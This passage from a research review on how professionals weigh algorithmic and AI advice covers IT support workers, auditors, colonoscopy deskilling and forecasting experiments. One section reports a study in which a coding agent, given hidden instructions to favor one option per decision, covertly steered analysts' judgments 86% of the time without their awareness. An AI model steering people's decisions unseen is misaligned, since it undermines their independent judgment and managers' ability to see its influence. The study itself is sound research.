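Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, argue that experience affects people's use of advice in two opposite ways. It makes them better able to judge a tool's advice, quickly at first and then more slowly, and it also makes them more averse to taking that advice. Let $A(x)$ be what ability adds to a worker's performance with the tool after $x$ years, and $V(x)$ what aversion takes away. The net benefit is

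$$B(x) = A(x) - V(x)$$

Another year of experience raises the benefit while ability grows faster than aversion, and lowers it once aversion grows faster. If the gains in ability shrink while aversion keeps growing, people with moderate experience should benefit most.

Allen and Choudhury tested this with 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. The workers resolved "tickets", requests for help with problems such as forgotten passwords. The company had more than 7,000 sets of instructions for doing so, and finding the right set could take half an hour. A new tool suggested likely sets and carried out the instructions once the worker chose a set. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers that. Most workers tried to resolve the same four tickets both by hand and with the tool.

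Only workers in the middle of the experience range did significantly better with the tool. Those with ten or more years did about equally well with or without it, and those with three years or fewer did worse with it, which surprised the researchers. Workers at both ends of the range often gave up on a ticket without trying any of the suggestions, even when the right one was on the screen.

The least and most experienced workers seem to have given up for different reasons. The least experienced gave up on hard tickets, which took their peers about nine minutes longer to resolve than the tickets they attempted. The most experienced gave up on easy and hard tickets alike. Yet among tickets that workers attempted with the tool, success rose steadily with experience. The most experienced workers were apparently the best at using the tool but often chose not to, though this comparison is weaker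 than the main one because workers chose which tickets to attempt.

In interviews, the veterans talked about consequences. One said that a senior person has to ask what happens if a key server goes down, and that an inexperienced employee would never think like that. This suggests a reason to refuse advice that has little to do with trust. If the advice is right with probability $p$, saves $g$ when it is right and costs $L$ when it is wrong, it is worth following only when $pg > (1-p)L$, or

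$$p > \frac{L}{g + L}$$

As an invented example, suppose that good advice saves 20 minutes and bad advice wastes two hours of a junior worker's time. He should follow any tool that is right more than 86% of the time, as this one is. If a senior worker has to answer for the outage and loses five hours, her threshold is 94%, which this tool doesn't meet, so she should do the job by hand. Some of what Allen and Choudhury call aversion may be this kind of caution. They scored only whether the ticket was resolved, so a worker who declined to run a risky fix got the same score as one who ran it and failed.

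The experiment also can't show algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because no colleague suggested the instructions. Nobody in the sample was over 35 or had more than 15 years of experience, so the downward part of the curve may look different in a profession where people practice for 30 or 40 years.

Years of service combine practice at a task with rank, and these can have opposite effects. In *Friend or Foe?* (2023), Wang, Gao and Agarwal separated the two in a field study of medical chart coders, who turn patients' records into standard codes. Coders with more practice at this task gained more from an AI system, but senior coders gained less than junior ones. Wang and colleagues traced the smaller gain to lower trust in the AI, which they think came from the senior coders' broader responsibilities. That fits what the IT veterans said about having to answer for the outcome. However,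 Wang and colleagues measured gains in productivity, so a senior coder who takes longer because she checks the AI's codes would seem to gain less, even if she catches more errors.

### Auditors who felt their skills going out of date

Advice that relies on new technology can also make a professional feel that the skills she built her career on count for less. In *Coping with changing skill requirements*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether this feeling makes experienced auditors discount good advice. The Illinois CPA Society's report, mentioned earlier, covered these experiments. Moone (2026) writes in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* that the researchers recruited auditors from several major firms in the Netherlands and had them work in person and on paper to prevent distractions.

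The auditors first ranked their professional skills. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026) reports that most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom, although audit firms now promote digital skills heavily. Some auditors then wrote about their weakest skill and others about their strongest. They then judged a discount rate proposed by a client's management, in what looked like an unrelated task.

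A discount rate converts future income into a present value, and a small change in the rate can change that value a lot. An asset that pays $10 million a year forever is worth $100 million at a rate of 10% and $125 million at 8%, so managers who want an asset to look valuable have a reason to argue for a low rate. In the experiment, management's rate was aggressive and a valuation specialist said so. The researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI, and kept the specialist's qualifications and conclusion the same.

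Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave a specialist's advice less weight when the specialist had relied heavily on AI. They also rated the specialist as less competent and the advice as worse. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill did not discount the AI-heavy advice. In a second experiment, the researchers added a neutral group who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-heavy advice more weight than this group did.

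In this task, auditors who discounted the specialist became more willing to accept management's aggressive figure. Auditors who think of themselves as skeptical may not notice this, because rejecting an AI-supported opinion can feel like skepticism. In Commerford and colleagues' study, auditors also sided with management more when the contrary evidence came from an AI system.

Peecher and colleagues argue that firms cause the same defensiveness when they keep telling senior staff which digital skills they lack. The experiments support this only indirectly, because the auditors wrote about a weakness they had named themselves, not one their employer had pointed out. The experiments also did not compare experienced auditors with junior ones, so they show that experienced auditors can feel threatened but not that they feel more threatened than junior auditors. Moone reports that the researchers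 suggest calling AI training "skill building" because "upskilling" can imply that people currently lack expertise.

The auditors became more open to AI-supported advice after thinking about what they were good at, whereas the self-rated experts in the finance experiment were the least open to advice. This may be partly because participants in the finance experiment had to give up an answer they had just chosen in order to take the advice. An auditor who took the specialist's advice could agree with one professional against another without admitting a mistake. The self-ratings in the finance experiment may also reflect other traits, such as stubbornness, while the researchers assigned the auditors' writing task. If these explanations are right, a firm should try to make senior staff feel secure about their place in the profession, without necessarily telling them they are right about the case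 at hand.

Both experiments used only good advice, and the IT tool's suggestions were mostly right. A remedy that makes people accept more good advice may also make them accept more bad advice, and no one has yet tested the writing exercise or the withheld recommendations for this effect.

### Growing used to a tool

In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the *theory of technology dominance* to explain why large professional firms had all but abandoned the expert systems of the 1980s, and how such systems affect their users. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory's eight propositions.

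Four of these propositions predict when people will rely on a system. Beginners rely on it less as they gain experience. Experienced people rely on it more when the task is more complex, when they know the system better, and when its approach is closer to their own. Two more propositions concern the quality of decisions. A novice who uses a system built on expert knowledge is likely to decide badly, because he may give it poor information and can't tell whether its answer is reasonable. An expert should decide better when she relies on a system whose expertise matches her own. The last two propositions are that continued use of the system erodes its users' skills, and that widespread use slows the growth of knowledge in the profession.

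Under this theory, a reviewer relies less on the software as she learns the job, but may later rely on it more as she gets used to it, particularly in complex cases, so her reliance won't necessarily keep falling over her career. Two equally skilled veterans could behave differently if one has used the software for ten years and the other for ten days.

The evidence is better for some of these propositions than for others. Sutton and colleagues cite two studies that found strong support for most of the predictions about reliance but couldn't test familiarity, because all the participants said that they knew the system well. A later analysis of more than 100,000 credit risk assessments supported that prediction too. On the quality of decisions, they cite a study of bankruptcy professionals in which a system's advice made novices more biased and helped experts to temper their usual biases.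 The results by seniority in mammography also fit. (Sutton and Arnold are reviewing evidence for their own theory, so a skeptic might have chosen other studies.)

As an example of skill loss, Sutton and colleagues describe a company that introduced software for a corporate tax planning task and dropped it a few years later. By then, the employees who had once done the task could no longer do it on their own. In the extended theory, experts lose skill because they stop practicing the work they leave to a system, and eventually they resemble novices and make novices' mistakes.

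Skill loss could lower both $s$ and $k$ from the previous section. Suppose that, of the cases the machine gets wrong, an expert at first gets 80% right on her own and keeps 75% of those answers, so she finishes with 60% right. After several years of letting the machine do most of the work, she might get only 60% right on her own and, being less sure of herself, keep only 65% of those answers. She would then finish with 39% right, despite having several more years of experience.

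A senior reviewer could also keep her skill but stop using it. Sutton and colleagues summarize a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey discuss *automation complacency*, where a person monitoring a system checks it too seldom and so misses a problem. Having other work to do makes complacency worse, and so does a long run of good performance by the system. In a common example from aviation, pilots tend to act on a cockpit warning without first reading the instruments that could confirm it. Experience with a reliable machine encourages complacency, and a senior reviewer may have more of that experience than anyone else in the office. If she rarely checks the machine's work, she will rarely find an error, so its record will look better to her than it is.

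### Colonoscopy after the software arrived

The best-known evidence that experts may do worse after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was switched on. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

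The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, on days without the software, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the drop, the doctors' long experience didn't prevent it.

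The design can't show whether the software caused the drop. The date determined whether the software was on, so doctors couldn't choose which patients to examine without it, but the comparison between autumn and winter wasn't randomized. All four centers adopted the software within about three weeks of one another, and the study included no center without it. Any other change that winter, such as in workload or the kinds of patients referred, could have produced the same drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the same concern about time trends, the mix of patients and the season.

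Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma in the second period were 0.73 times those in the first before adjusting for age and sex, and 0.69 times after, so these differences don't explain the drop. Other differences between the patients might explain it. The reason for a colonoscopy strongly affects how likely a doctor is to find something, and the researchers didn't know the reason for 37% of the patients.

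It is also unclear how much harm a drop like this would do. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, at about 6 per 100 examinations, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a change.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, whether or not it was an adenoma. The table covers only examinations without AI.

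| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection after exposure to AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The detection rate did not change significantly in either Norwegian group. The inexperienced doctors' rate seems to have risen, but mainly because those with high rates did more of the later examinations, and the odds ratio adjusts for this. Three of the six experienced doctors improved and three got worse.

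This is weaker evidence against skill loss than it may appear. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the experienced doctors' detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the one in Poland. The Norwegian doctors also had less opportunity to become dependent on the software. The experienced ones found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it.

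Another difference is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. They point to an earlier study in which doctors' eyes traveled less across the screen when the software was running. A doctor used to having growths marked for her might search less widely on a day without the software, even if she hasn't forgotten how to recognize them. If so, the problem would be her attention, and she would be most likely to miss growths in a clinic where the software is usually on but occasionally off.

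Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors for three years after their clinic introduced detection software. The doctors' detection rate without the software held steady, and those who had already been good at finding adenomas got better. But three years of practice would normally improve a doctor's detection, which could have hidden a loss caused by the software.

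## Complexity, subjectivity and how easily advice can be checked

The same reviewer can treat a machine's advice differently from one task to the next. An auditor may accept software's answer on one account without checking it and question its answer on another, though her skill, confidence and habits haven't changed. A common explanation, that professionals resist machines on "complex" or "subjective" work, conflates three features of a task: how hard it is, whether it has a right answer, and how much effort it takes to check an answer that someone else supplies.

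| Task | Is it hard? | Is there a right answer? | What does it take to check a machine's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice behind a discrepancy in the accounts | Yes | Yes | A minute to read the invoice |
| Estimate the share of tumor cells in a tissue image | Yes | Yes | About as long as doing it unaided |
| Estimate a bank's losses on its current loans | Yes | Yes, but only years later | Nobody can do it yet |
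| Decide whether to measure farms' productivity per hectare or per dollar spent | No | No | Nothing exists to check it against |

Each feature suggests a different prediction. If a task is hard, reviewers should lean more on advice, because their own judgment is less accurate. If a task has no right answer, they should resist advice from a machine, because they think such tasks need human judgment. If advice is hard to check, they should have trouble telling good advice from bad, and their reliance on it should depend on other things, such as who or what gave it.

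### Tasks without a right answer

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that consumers rely less on algorithms for tasks that seem subjective, such as giving dating advice, even though algorithms often do better than people. One reason was that consumers doubted algorithms had the necessary abilities. Making the same task seem more objective increased their trust in an algorithm.

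*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, suggests instead that people prefer AI to humans when they think AI is more capable at the task and see no need for *personalization*, meaning attention to the particulars of one person's case. Otherwise, they prefer humans. The analysis combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

The meta-analysis reports these preferences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The preference for AI under the favorable conditions was 0.27, and the preference for humans under all other conditions was −0.50. Both effects are modest. If one person rated an AI and another rated a human, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time under the favorable conditions, and the human would get it about 64% of the time under the others.

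The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. This version splits the tasks at the median rating for AI's capability and at the median for the need for personalization:

| | Less need for personalization | More need for personalization |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Perceived capability made a large difference where people saw little need for personalization, and almost none where they saw more. The −0.70 depends partly on eight outliers; without them, the three negative figures lie between −0.36 and −0.47. Results also varied a lot within each group. Even in the favorable group, 80% of new studies should find effects between −0.26 and 0.66, so a new study could easily find aversion.

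To test something closer to the usual idea of subjectivity, the researchers also had 13 coders rate how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of 93 decisions involved. Neither rating helped predict when people would prefer AI. Even for highly analytical tasks with little need for personalization, people leaned slightly toward humans (−0.20). These results count against a simple rule that people trust machines with logic and humans with feelings.

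Very little of this evidence concerns professionals. Many of the included articles are about consumers, patients, job applicants, restaurant customers or passengers in self-driving cars. Few of the titles concern professionals who receive advice, though one is about whether teachers take account of computerized expert models. A patient who wants a human doctor is thinking of her own care, whereas a radiologist who gets a second opinion from software is judging someone else's case and may have to defend the result. The radiologist's nearest equivalent to the patient's wish for personalized care is probably a belief that every case is unique.

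Attitudes can also be a poor guide to decisions. The meta-analysis found stronger appreciation when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, even though donating is a highly value-laden decision. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

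The simple prediction that people discount algorithmic advice more when a task is subjective looked doubtful for professionals. The auditors in Commerford and colleagues' experiment discounted the AI system's evidence when management had used objective inputs, but not when it had used subjective ones. However, the experiment varied the objectivity of management's estimate, which competed with the AI's evidence. A better test would have professionals make subjective decisions themselves, with advice from a machine.

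### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out work in several steps, for example by writing code, running it and reporting the results. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested that assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. The participants used Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, where the researchers also work.

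Each participant analyzed data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), reports that about 40% of members had enrolled and that the board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3% to 4%. The board hadn't defined "productivity". On the way to a recommendation, the analysts had to make four decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists in English:

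| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted comparison of levels |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Each farm equally | By production |

*Difference-in-differences* compares how much the enrolled farms changed after joining with how much the other farms changed over the same period. The alternative compares the two groups' productivity directly, after adjusting for known differences. A competent analyst could defend either option in every row, but each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. If one measure put the gain at 5% and another at 2%, for instance, the choice between them would determine whether the service met the board's standard.

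For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favor. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the agent received its side through hidden instructions, which told it to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a side.

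The analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be 50%, since a coin flip can't know what an analyst prefers. Let $f$ be the share of decisions that match the agent's side, and suppose that the agent settles a share $c$ of them while the rest come out the same whatever it favors. Half of those remaining decisions will match the agent's side by luck, so

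$$f = c + \frac{1-c}{2}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad c = 2f - 1$$

With $f$ at 86%, $c$ is 72%. On this simple model, the agent's preference determined about 72% of the decisions, and in another 14% the analysts happened to choose the option it favored. The same figure appears in another form in the registered analysis, where an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if her agent favored it than if her agent favored the alternative.

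When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. But in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, so the 60% probably comes from a few dozen decisions at most. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent therefore mostly gave experts an opinion before they had formed their own, rather than changing one they already held.

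The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. Its assigned side on that question moved recommendations by an estimated 17 points (p = 0.069), and it seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that their own estimate didn't support (p = 0.11), but both results could be chance. The agent may have had more influence through the earlier steps. Its assigned sides on the four analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result makes sense because an analyst who accepts four choices that push the estimate up will usually end with a high estimate and recommend the service.

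Afterward, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In justifying their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. The analysts may still have known what had influenced them, since someone who accepts a good argument should give it as her reason, whoever made it first. They also recalled most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it. Either way, a manager who read the justifications would have learned almost nothing about the agent's part in the analysis.

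### Did experience protect the analysts?

According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. This result is weak on its own because the 50 analysts went against the agent in only about 28 of their 200 decisions. If junior analysts had resisted 10% of the time and senior ones 16%, a study of this size would probably have missed the difference.

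The overall figure rules out strong protection, at least from a few years of experience. Cornelißen reports that just under a third of the analysts had worked in analysis for two years or less. Even if all of those, about 16 people, followed the agent every time, the other 34 must have followed it in about 108 of their 136 decisions, or 79%. If any of the junior analysts did not always follow it, the figure for the others would be higher.

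新智元 reports that 65% of the analysts had a graduate degree or at least six years of experience, and that 90% rated themselves as proficient or expert. All of them had passed a test of causal inference, but they were new to agriculture. A farm economist who has argued for years about yield per hectare would probably have had an opinion on it before seeing the agent's advice, and the study can't show whether she would have kept that opinion.

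The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the result they want, and registering late weakens that protection. This hardly matters for the main finding, because no reasonable analysis would show a 72-point difference if the coin flip had no influence. The larger doubt is whether the result applies outside this one task with synthetic data, since the researchers had told the agent to argue for one side. An ordinary agent may argue less, but it would still have a preference, because an agent without an assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

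### Why this isn't overreliance

The analysts chose between two defensible options, so their deference to the agent doesn't count as overreliance, which requires wrong advice. An analyst who moved from yield per hectare to yield per dollar made no error that anyone could score. The 86% therefore can't be compared with the error rates of radiologists who accept a false reading, and it can't count as appropriate reliance either. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that earlier research on overreliance generally assumes that each decision has a right answer.

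The result isn't evidence of algorithm appreciation either, because no analyst heard the same arguments from a person. A colleague who had written all the code and made an honest case for one option might have influenced the analysts just as much.

Deference without error can still do harm. An organization that asks an expert to make a judgment call usually wants her priorities and her knowledge of the circumstances in the answer, and it may treat her signature as evidence that she supplied them. It may also ask a second expert in order to get an independent opinion. Suppose that two analysts working alone would each be equally likely to choose either option. They would agree on a given decision half the time, and on all four decisions about 6% of the time. If both use an agent with the same preferences and follow it 86% of the time, the chance that they agree on one decision is

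$$0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76$$

and the chance that they agree on all four is about 33%, assuming that each decision is independent of the others. The board would see two experts reach the same conclusion by the same route more than five times as often as before, and it would have no way to see that the agreement came from the agent. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus where many teams use the same model.

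How strongly the experiment counts against the prediction about subjectivity depends on what "subjective" means. If it means only that a task has no right answer, the prediction failed, because the analysts mostly didn't resist the agent. But Castelo and colleagues' examples involve taste and feeling, while the choice of a statistical method looks technical even when it depends on values. These decisions would probably fall among those for which AI seems capable and personalization unnecessary, where the meta-analysis predicts AI appreciation. Professionals may still resist AI in judgments about feeling, such as whether a defendant is remorseful.

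### Hard tasks and uncertain ones

The prediction about difficulty has a sound basis, but difficulty justifies relying more on advice only when it increases the reviewer's errors by a larger factor than the machine's. By the best-weight formula given earlier, a reviewer who is as accurate as the machine should give its advice a weight of 0.5. If a harder case doubles the standard deviation of her errors and leaves the machine's unchanged, the weight rises to 0.8. If it doubles both, the weight stays at 0.5.

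People seem to use more human advice on harder tasks, according to earlier research summarized in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023). In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) tested whether this holds for algorithms. Online participants estimated how many people were in photographs of crowds and saw advice labeled as coming from either an algorithm or a large group of other people. As the task became harder, participants relied more on the algorithm relative to the group. They were also quicker to disregard bad advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Counting a crowd has a right answer, and it's easy to believe that a machine handles a large crowd better than a person does.

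Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), whose work Ulla and Commerford also summarize, found that people resisted an algorithm's advice more when a forecast was more uncertain. This is compatible with the previous finding, although it appears to contradict it, because uncertainty differs from difficulty. A large crowd is hard to count but its size is fixed, whereas next year's interest rate depends partly on events that no one can foresee.

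Unforeseeable events don't by themselves justify less reliance on a machine. If they add the same error, with variance $\tau^2$, to the reviewer's forecast and the machine's, the variance of her final error rises by $\tau^2$ whatever weight she gives the machine, so the best weight doesn't change. Both will make larger errors when the future is less predictable. A reviewer who compares the machine with perfection rather than with her own forecasts will therefore rely on it too little when both are doing badly.

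Uncertainty justifies caution about an algorithm if it increases the algorithm's errors more than the reviewer's. This could happen when the economy changes and a fixed formula keeps applying past patterns. Dietvorst and Bharti suggested that people think algorithms use one approach whatever happens, while humans can adapt. Ulla and Commerford noted that many algorithms no longer fit that description because they learn from new data.

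In the first experiment, auditors assessed whether a client had overstated the value of a patent. The audit firm's algorithm gave a different value from the client's. Some auditors read that the algorithm was *static*, meaning it can't adapt, and others that it was a *learning* algorithm, which can. The researchers also varied the economic information, so that an important input to the valuation looked either fairly certain or quite uncertain. They treated a larger proposed correction to the client's figure as greater reliance on the algorithm.

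When uncertainty was high, the auditors relied more on the learning algorithm than on the static one. Greater uncertainty reduced their reliance on the static algorithm, as in Dietvorst and Bharti's work, but not on the learning algorithm. In a second experiment, participants acted as a company's accounting manager. They valued the patent themselves before seeing the algorithm's value, so the researchers could measure how much they changed their estimates. Under high uncertainty, they again gave more weight to the learning algorithm, apparently because they trusted it more. According to Gies College of Business, these participants had business degrees and were recruited online, so only the first experiment tested working auditors.

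The auditors' reaction may well have been sensible, because a formula that can't adapt probably does get worse in a changing economy, while one that learns may keep up. But they had only the firm's word that the algorithm could learn, and such a claim is easy to make. The experiments also had no human advisor, so they can't show whether the auditors would have preferred a person to either algorithm. Nobody knows what the patent was worth, so the larger corrections may not have been better.

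Accountants in this experiment passed over a static algorithm, which works predictably, and chose one that was harder to inspect, even though they have to document how they reach a conclusion. Their beliefs about what the algorithm could do mattered more to this choice than how easily someone could check it.

AI advice can also lead people to answer hard questions when they should decline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. The questions were hard and chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, participants almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made them more careful, but they still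 declined far less often than people without AI. The participants weren't professionals, who may be more used to holding back. But many professional reviewers can also decline to decide, by ordering another test or sending a file to a colleague, and AI advice could make them do so less often.

### What checking costs

A reviewer who can check advice cheaply doesn't need an opinion of the machine that gave it. Suppose that the advice is wrong with probability $q$, that a check would reveal the error with probability $d$, and that acting on wrong advice costs $L$. If a check costs $c$, it pays when

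$$q\,d\,L > c$$

In a hypothetical example, a tool is wrong 5% of the time, and each undetected error takes five hours to fix. An expert who would catch 80% of the errors saves an average of 12 minutes of repair time by checking, so an 8-minute check is worthwhile. A novice who would catch only 30% saves 4.5 minutes, so if his check takes 20 minutes, he is better off accepting the advice without checking.

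Skill therefore gives a reviewer more reason to check, because she checks faster and finds more errors. But experience with a reliable tool can lead her to check less. If she comes to believe that the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, she will expect a check to save only 2.4 minutes and will stop checking, even if the true error rate is still 5%. When no check could reveal an error, $d$ is zero and checking saves no time, however skilled she is.

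In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science think aloud while using an AI agent on a hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the work into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. This suggests that expertise can protect people from errors by making them check, but the sample is too small to establish it. A manager who counted finished tasks would have rated the experts' caution as poor performance.

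The closest evidence on reviewers is Commerford and Holman's (2022) *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*. They gave 98 audit managers the case of an insurer that had set aside too little money to pay claims. The audit firm's own evidence put the shortfall at $28 million. Some managers read that this evidence came from a human specialist, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. Half of each group got a memo that only outlined the methods and assumptions, and the other half got a fuller, more precise account. Each manager then proposed a correction.

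With the brief memo, the managers proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI system than when it came from the human specialist, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. With the detailed memo, they relied more on the AI system and less on the human specialist, so that the two had about the same influence. Commerford and Holman explain this with the *elaboration likelihood model*, a theory from the psychology of persuasion. It holds that people judge a message on its merits when they have the motivation and the means to think about it. Otherwise, they rely on simple cues, such as whether the source is an expert or a machine.

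The ease of examining the evidence can explain why the aversion disappeared, but subjectivity can't, because the case was equally subjective whichever memo the managers read. Ease of examination would also explain why detail affected the two sources differently. The managers seem to have started out giving the specialist too much credit, or the machine too little, and to have corrected this once they had something to examine.

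But a fuller explanation didn't let the managers check the answer. They couldn't rerun the calculations, and the case had no known right answer, so the same corrections from both groups might have been equally mistaken. An explanation can also be detailed and false, like the one that cited an invented muscle test in the Pakistan trial. Commerford and Holman used evidence of the same quality throughout. To test whether detail helps auditors tell good evidence from bad, they would also have had to give some managers a detailed memo with a flaw in it.

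Ease of checking seems to explain the farming experiment better than subjectivity does. Analysts with an agent did well on the parts of the analysis where mistakes are possible. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 11 chose to work without AI, according to 新智元. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI (about 6 of 11) and 6% of those done with it (about 3 of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Because the analysts weren't assigned to the groups at random, those who declined AI may have differed in skill or in how they liked to work. The low rate of flaws may also reflect the agent's programming skill more than any checking by the analysts. On the four judgment calls, no check could have shown the agent to be wrong, and the option it favored usually prevailed.

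On this account, the effort of checking predicts how well reviewers' reliance on a machine tracks the quality of its advice, but not how much they rely on it. When they can't check the advice, they may rely on it too little, like the audit managers with the brief memo, or accept almost anything reasonable, like the analysts. Which they do seems to depend more on how capable they think the machine is and whether they already have another answer. The audit managers could fall back on the client's estimate, while most of the analysts hadn't taken a position before the agent gave its advice.

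Reviewers can leave errors uncorrected even when advice is easy to check. The Greek teachers had a list of the correct answers beside each exercise, and they still left much of the error in both harsh and lenient grades. Some may not have looked at the list, and others may have looked but given the earlier grader the benefit of the doubt. None of these experiments varied only the effort needed to check advice. A direct test would give reviewers the same right and wrong advice on the same cases and change only how long it takes to check, for example by giving half the reviewers a link from each of the machine's claims to the relevant page. If experience protects reviewers by making them better checkers, experienced reviewers' advantage should be largest when checking takes skill but not much time, and should disappear when no check is possible.

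## What reviewers learn from the machine's visible errors

A reviewer who works with a machine for long enough will see it make a mistake. Ideally, she would learn from the mistake how often to doubt the machine, and on what kind of case. Forecasting experiments suggest that people often overreact and stop using a machine that still forecasts better than they do. In a recent trial, though, most physicians failed to notice that all of a machine's answers had become wrong.

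### People who watched a model make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three, people read facts from real MBA students' applications and predicted how each student had ranked in the class. In the other two, they predicted where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same kind of information. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the states.

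In four of the experiments, participants chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine a cash bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was a stranger. The researchers varied what participants saw before choosing. Some made 10 or 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each one. Others saw the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third group did both, and a control group did neither.

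*Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data from the largest experiment, on airline passengers, gives the number of people who chose the model:

| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model perform lowered the share of people who chose it from 57% to 43%. People's choices did not change significantly when they saw their own forecasts, although their errors were about twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four experiments the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

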